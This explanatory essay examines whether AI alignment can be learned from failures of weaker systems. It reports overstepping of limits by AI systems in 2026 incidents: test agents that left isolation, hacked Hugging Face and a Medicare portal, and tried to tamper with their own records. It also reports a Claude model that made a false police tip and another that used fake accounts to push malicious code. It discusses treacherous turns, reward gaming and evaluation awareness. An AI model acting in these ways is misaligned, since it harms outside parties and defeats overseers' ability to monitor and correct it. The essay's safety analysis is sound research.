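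It may be unclear which event is the first critical try. Many researchers hope to hand over the work of making AI safe to AIs. One of Yudkowsky's commenters notes that the first critical try in such a plan could be the whole handover, the first moment when the AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence they eventually build. The commenter expects most of the difficulty to be in the handover. If that is right, the most important decision might look like an ordinary choice about how to organise research.

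In practice, it matters how long people can still stop the AI. A company can withdraw a product from its own servers almost at once, but it can't recall weights that have spread to computers it doesn't control. Kokotajlo wouldn't call a try critical if developers could still notice a problem and shut the AI down in time. Checks are therefore most useful before a company gives an AI more access, whether or not it plans a launch.

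### Why physicists could trust the first nuclear test

Physicists considered a similar danger in the 1940s. Edward Teller, who was working on the American atomic bomb, suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse nitrogen in the air, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Testing gradually larger bombs would not have been a safe way to find out. A commenter on *Irretrievability* argues that there is no point in testing a bomb with a tenth of the power, then one with a fifth, and continuing because the atmosphere hasn't caught fire yet.

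For the reaction to spread, the heated air would have to gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it, mainly as radiation. The physicists calculated the losses and put an upper limit on the gains, using pessimistic figures for anything they hadn't measured. The losses were still larger, so the reaction would die out. The first test was a critical try, but known physics gave good reason to think this particular failure wouldn't happen.

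NASA also knew the physics, and Mars Observer was still lost. NASA needed everything important on the craft to work, so it had to foresee every serious fault. The bomb's designers, by contrast, had to rule out only one outcome, and they could do that without predicting the explosion in detail. A comparable argument for superintelligence would require showing only that nothing the AI did could lead to a catastrophe, not predicting everything it did.

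No one has such an argument for the kind of AI that companies now build. Engineers know that a nuclear reaction grows once each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron, but Adler points out that nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI. Perplexity and capability scores measure how well a model performs, and a model could score equally well whether or not it would turn against people.

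Knowing a safety limit helps only if people stay within it. According to another of Yudkowsky's commenters, at least two people calculated before the Chernobyl disaster how a reactor of that type could explode, under the same conditions in which one did in 1986. The authorities considered the technical solution too expensive, so the manuals included an instruction to keep the reactor away from those conditions. But the control room didn't display the number operators needed to follow that instruction, which had to be calculated by a computer in a separate building.

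## Could failures of weaker systems teach us enough?

AI developers have no calculation like the one that reassured physicists before the first nuclear test, so they have to rely on what they learn from weaker AIs. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree about how much of what they learn will still apply to an AI that could disempower humanity.

### The case for trial and error

In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities in the essay "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He expected experiments with weaker AIs to provide "a lot of feedback about what works", as experiments do in most research and development.

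Sam Marks, another AI researcher, commented that this might be true even of deception. AIs may start trying to deceive people before they are good at it. Developers would then catch some of the clumsy attempts, and could find out what kind of training led to them and test remedies on an AI too weak to do much harm.

Matthew Barnett objects to the phrase "first try." If it means that the first general AI has to be aligned or everyone dies, he thinks it is probably wrong, because today's AI is already fairly general and far too weak to disempower humanity. He expects people to make many attempts at aligning general AI before any AI becomes more powerful than the rest of humanity combined, so the attempt that worries Yudkowsky would come late in the series. If the phrase means only that nobody could take AI back once everyone was using it, Barnett says the same is true of electricity and the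 internet.

This is partly a dispute about words, since Yudkowsky's first critical try can come after any number of attempts with weaker AIs. Barnett's more important claim is that these attempts will provide evidence about the stronger AIs that follow.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, develop this argument in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Like Kraus, they doubt that there is a sharp line between AI that is too weak to resist control and AI that could kill everyone. Nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, for example, but it couldn't take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a similar intermediate stage, where people can observe and correct problems.

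They also argue that this approach has already worked. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions, without anyone discovering a general solution to alignment. The company released models, noticed problems and fixed them in later versions. (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, so they have an interest in the answer.)

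The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is good evidence that trial and error can remove faults that people can see, but much weaker evidence about faults that would appear only once an AI had more power.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom called such a fault the treacherous turn in his 2014 book. An AI whose aims conflict with human aims behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or retrain it. It stops behaving well once it is strong enough to get its way.

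Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, continuing to serve people at 10 and getting caught at 0. If an attempt has a probability p of success, its expected value is 100p, so the AI makes one only if p is above 10%. While p is below 10%, the AI behaves as a loyal one would, and people could watch it for years without noticing a difference. Once p rises above 10%, it attempts a takeover, even though its aims haven't changed.

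A turn of this kind doesn't require a plan to deceive anyone. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to please its makers. While it is weak, it can only do this by being useful. Once it is clever enough, it discovers that it could implant electrodes in their brains and keep them permanently delighted. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay that argues Yudkowsky is overconfident, gives a similar example in which an AI replaces people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. A weak AI in training can't do either of these things, so its developers can't check whether it would do them if it could.

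Yudkowsky argues more generally that safe tests differ from dangerous use because they are safe. He compares developers to philosophers in a Greek city who want to choose a trustworthy dictator by observing a boy's behavior. The boy knows that adults are watching and can punish him. As dictator, he would have an adult's mind, and nobody would have power over him.

Barnett and colleagues reply that one could use this reasoning against anyone. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous, or might be plotting to poison everyone. Without specific evidence of a plot, we assume there isn't one. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat AIs' friendly behaviour as weak evidence about the AIs' motives, and so hold a theory that no observation of today's AIs could refute.

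They are right that the possibility of deception isn't evidence of it. But we trust colleagues partly because we know from long experience that very few people are poisoners, and nobody has comparable experience of AIs that could take over. The idea of a treacherous turn also leads to some testable predictions. A deceptive AI should behave worse when it believes nobody is watching, and one that isn't yet good at deception should sometimes give itself away.

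How much a clean record should reassure us depends on how often a deceptive AI would give itself away. Suppose we initially think an AI is equally likely to be loyal or deceptive, and a deceptive one would give itself away in one test out of 100. If the tests are independent, a deceptive AI would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of passing 300 of them, so a clean record would reduce our estimate that the AI is deceptive from 50% to about 5%. But if it would give itself away in only one test out of 10,000, it would pass all 300 about 97% of the time, and our estimate would hardly change.

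Marks's argument therefore works best if AIs spend a long time being bad at deception. Developers would also have to use that time well. If they retrained every AI they caught without removing the reason it was deceptive, they might end up with one that was just as deceptive and harder to catch.

One of Yudkowsky's commenters thinks the answer depends mainly on what kind of AI a failure of alignment usually produces. People can probably survive the failure and learn from it if the AI cheats at its tasks or misapplies its training in new situations, but they may not be able to if it wants to seize power and is waiting for a chance.

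### Could AI do the safety research?

Researchers who hope to hand safety work over to AIs would only have to align AIs about as capable as good human researchers. Those AIs would then solve the remaining problems. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives the hypothetical example of 10,000 copies of the most trustworthy researchers, each working at ten times human speed. In three months, they would do as much work as one person could in 25,000 years.

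These AIs could build a superintelligence in stages. The essay suggests starting with an AI that reliably follows instructions on research tasks that take a person 12 months. Its developers would then ask it to build an AI they can trust with 24-month tasks, and so on. A weaker AI can supervise a stronger one if it has information the stronger one lacks. For example, it could collect past forecasting questions and their answers, train its successor on the questions, and use the answers to score its predictions.

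Whether this works depends on whether small faults shrink or grow as each AI builds the next. Suppose that each AI's tendency to disobey is c times that of the AI that built it. Over ten generations, the tendency falls by almost 90% if c is 0.8 and grows sixfold if c is 1.2. The essay expresses the hope that an AI that mostly follows instructions will build one that follows them better, which would put c below 1. Nobody has measured c for AIs that build their own successors, and it might change as they become more capable.

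Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their book that an AI of merely human ability couldn't solve the problem. They argue that an AI able to solve it would have to be cleverer than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should trust such an AI until the problem had been solved. The essay answers that thousands of trustworthy research AIs working together could do what no single one could. This seems reasonable, since human research also depends on large groups of people who mostly aren't geniuses.

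A commenter on the essay raises the more difficult problem of how anyone would check the work. Claude still cheats at hour-long programming tasks, though a program can often catch it. It is much harder to check whether a proposed change would make an AI more trustworthy. Another commenter recalls an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the people scoring it couldn't tell the difference. An AI might learn to write convincing but wrong arguments for safety in the same way.

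The models' poor results on TASTE, which tests how well they judge safety proposals, make this worry more serious. AI can already reduce alignment failures that people know how to measure, but the plan depends on AI finding failures that people don't know how to measure.

### The incidents of 2026

Much of this argument was hypothetical until 2026, when leading AI companies disclosed that their agents had repeatedly exceeded their permissions and affected outsiders. In the most serious known case, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

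OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. They coordinated, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. OpenAI concluded that the models were trying to solve the test problems, and that an internal research model was responsible for much of the activity.

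Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but OpenAI's on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the test. About a month earlier, another team had noticed agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI later admitted that some of these warning signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

The company also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour. When the proper tools weren't available or didn't work, some agents found unintended ways to complete their tasks, and the scoring sometimes rewarded them for it. This complicates the optimistic account of progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5, because trial and error strengthens whatever scores well, which in this case included behaviour that OpenAI was trying to prevent.

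In another incident, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents released to parliament:

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
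| 12 August | OpenAI had recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the weakness | 88 |

OpenAI discovered the breach only when it looked back through billions of training and evaluation runs. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept any access to the portal.

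Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents…* reported that OpenAI had published 19 such cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) adds that OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties by late September and was still reviewing past activity. According to Sabin, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

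On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. In one case from July, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and criticised Anthropic for taking two months to detect and report the incident.

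OpenAI then paused some of its work on models and delayed the release of its next one, Astra. Its technical report describes plans to secure its research systems better, monitor the models' reasoning, improve alignment training and centralise its response to incidents. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The Australian government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review.

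The incidents show that serious errors do get out of the laboratory, and that people have so far been able to recover from them, even when they couldn't be sure of undoing the harm. OpenAI removed users' images that had ended up on hosting sites, for example, but it can't be sure that nobody had copied them. People could still investigate, repair the affected systems and change how they trained and tested the next models.

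This is roughly what Christiano and Marks hoped for. Agents that tried to tamper with their records got caught, and developers could study them. But developers can't tell from a list of known failures how many others went unnoticed. An AI that concealed its actions well wouldn't be on the list. OpenAI missed the Medicare breach for weeks even though it had the records.

The list also doesn't give a reliable rate of failure, because the number of cases depends on how hard the companies look for them. Barnett and colleagues had called harmful behaviour by AI rare, and that may be true of any one conversation or task. But if one run in ten million went seriously wrong, a billion runs would produce a hundred incidents.

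The incidents also can't show that people could recover in the same way from the failure of an AI that could disempower them. These agents were apparently trying to complete their tasks, and OpenAI could still stop and retrain them. Even under those conditions, people saw early signs of trouble and let the test continue. To learn from the failures of weaker AIs, developers have to notice them, understand them and be willing to interrupt their work.

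### Low risk from limited ability

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's previous rating was "very low". The report also disclosed that Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its automatic filters against the misuse of chemistry and biology.

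In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

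The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of its report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review, but METR states that nothing was redacted and no conclusions changed. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also depended partly on the limited abilities of the models at the time.

A model's limited ability is a good reason to think it is safe now, but this reason weakens as models improve. Developers would then need good evidence that a more capable model wouldn't misuse its abilities. They usually look for it by testing how models behave, but models increasingly seem to recognise the tests.

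Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model might detect that a company in the task doesn't exist, or that someone has made it suspiciously easy to misbehave. If it then behaves well, the developers can't tell whether it would have done so without those clues. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its assessment, that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In November, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, reported more signs of evaluation awareness in the model.

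During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both considered it the most aggressive model tested, and that newer models behaved better. But the two organisations disagreed about whether this was because training had improved or because the newer models knew they were being tested. If training had improved, people would have learned from a failure, but they would have learned much less than they thought if the models had only become better at recognising tests.

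Developers can try to make tests more realistic, or look at how models behave in ordinary use. In a March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident in its verdict without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Real use can be better evidence than a test because the model has no test to recognise. But looking for dangerous faults this way is acceptable only if people could survive finding one, and with an AI that could disempower humanity, the evidence would come too late.

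### Fewer chances to learn during an explosion

Trial and error works best if each new AI is only slightly more capable than the last and people have time to study it. An intelligence explosion could make both conditions harder to meet.

Suppose, for illustration, that software efficiency has to double eight times to get from an AI that is safely weak to one that could take over. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues, all eight take three years. A company that trains a new model every three months would produce 12 models in that time.

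If research becomes ten times faster, the eight doublings take only 3.6 months. If training still takes three months, the company has time for just one new model, which would be nearly seven doublings ahead of its predecessor. Any lessons from the old model would have to apply across that gap. If training also becomes ten times faster, the company still produces 12 models, but a new one arrives about every nine days. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach came after 83 days, enough time for the hypothetical company to train nine more models.

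One of Yudkowsky's commenters describes this as a problem of control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course. People lose control if the system drifts off course faster than they can correct it. Viking 1 failed because engineers lost the means to correct it, and Mars Observer failed because they didn't know anything needed correcting. Either could happen with AI, and faster progress would leave less time to prevent it.

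AI could also make correction faster. The same AIs that speed up research could look for faults, monitor other AIs and design better tests. Chan and colleagues suggest that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, risks and defences might both advance at the speed of AI. AI would help most with work that doesn't have to wait for people. Even if an AI had discovered the Medicare breach within minutes, OpenAI's email might still have gone unread for a day and a half.

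But if people leave most of the research to AI, they may also lose the experience they need to notice when something is wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could corrupt the development of its successors. People would then have to detect the fault in an AI they hadn't built, using tools other AIs had designed, before that AI trained the next one.
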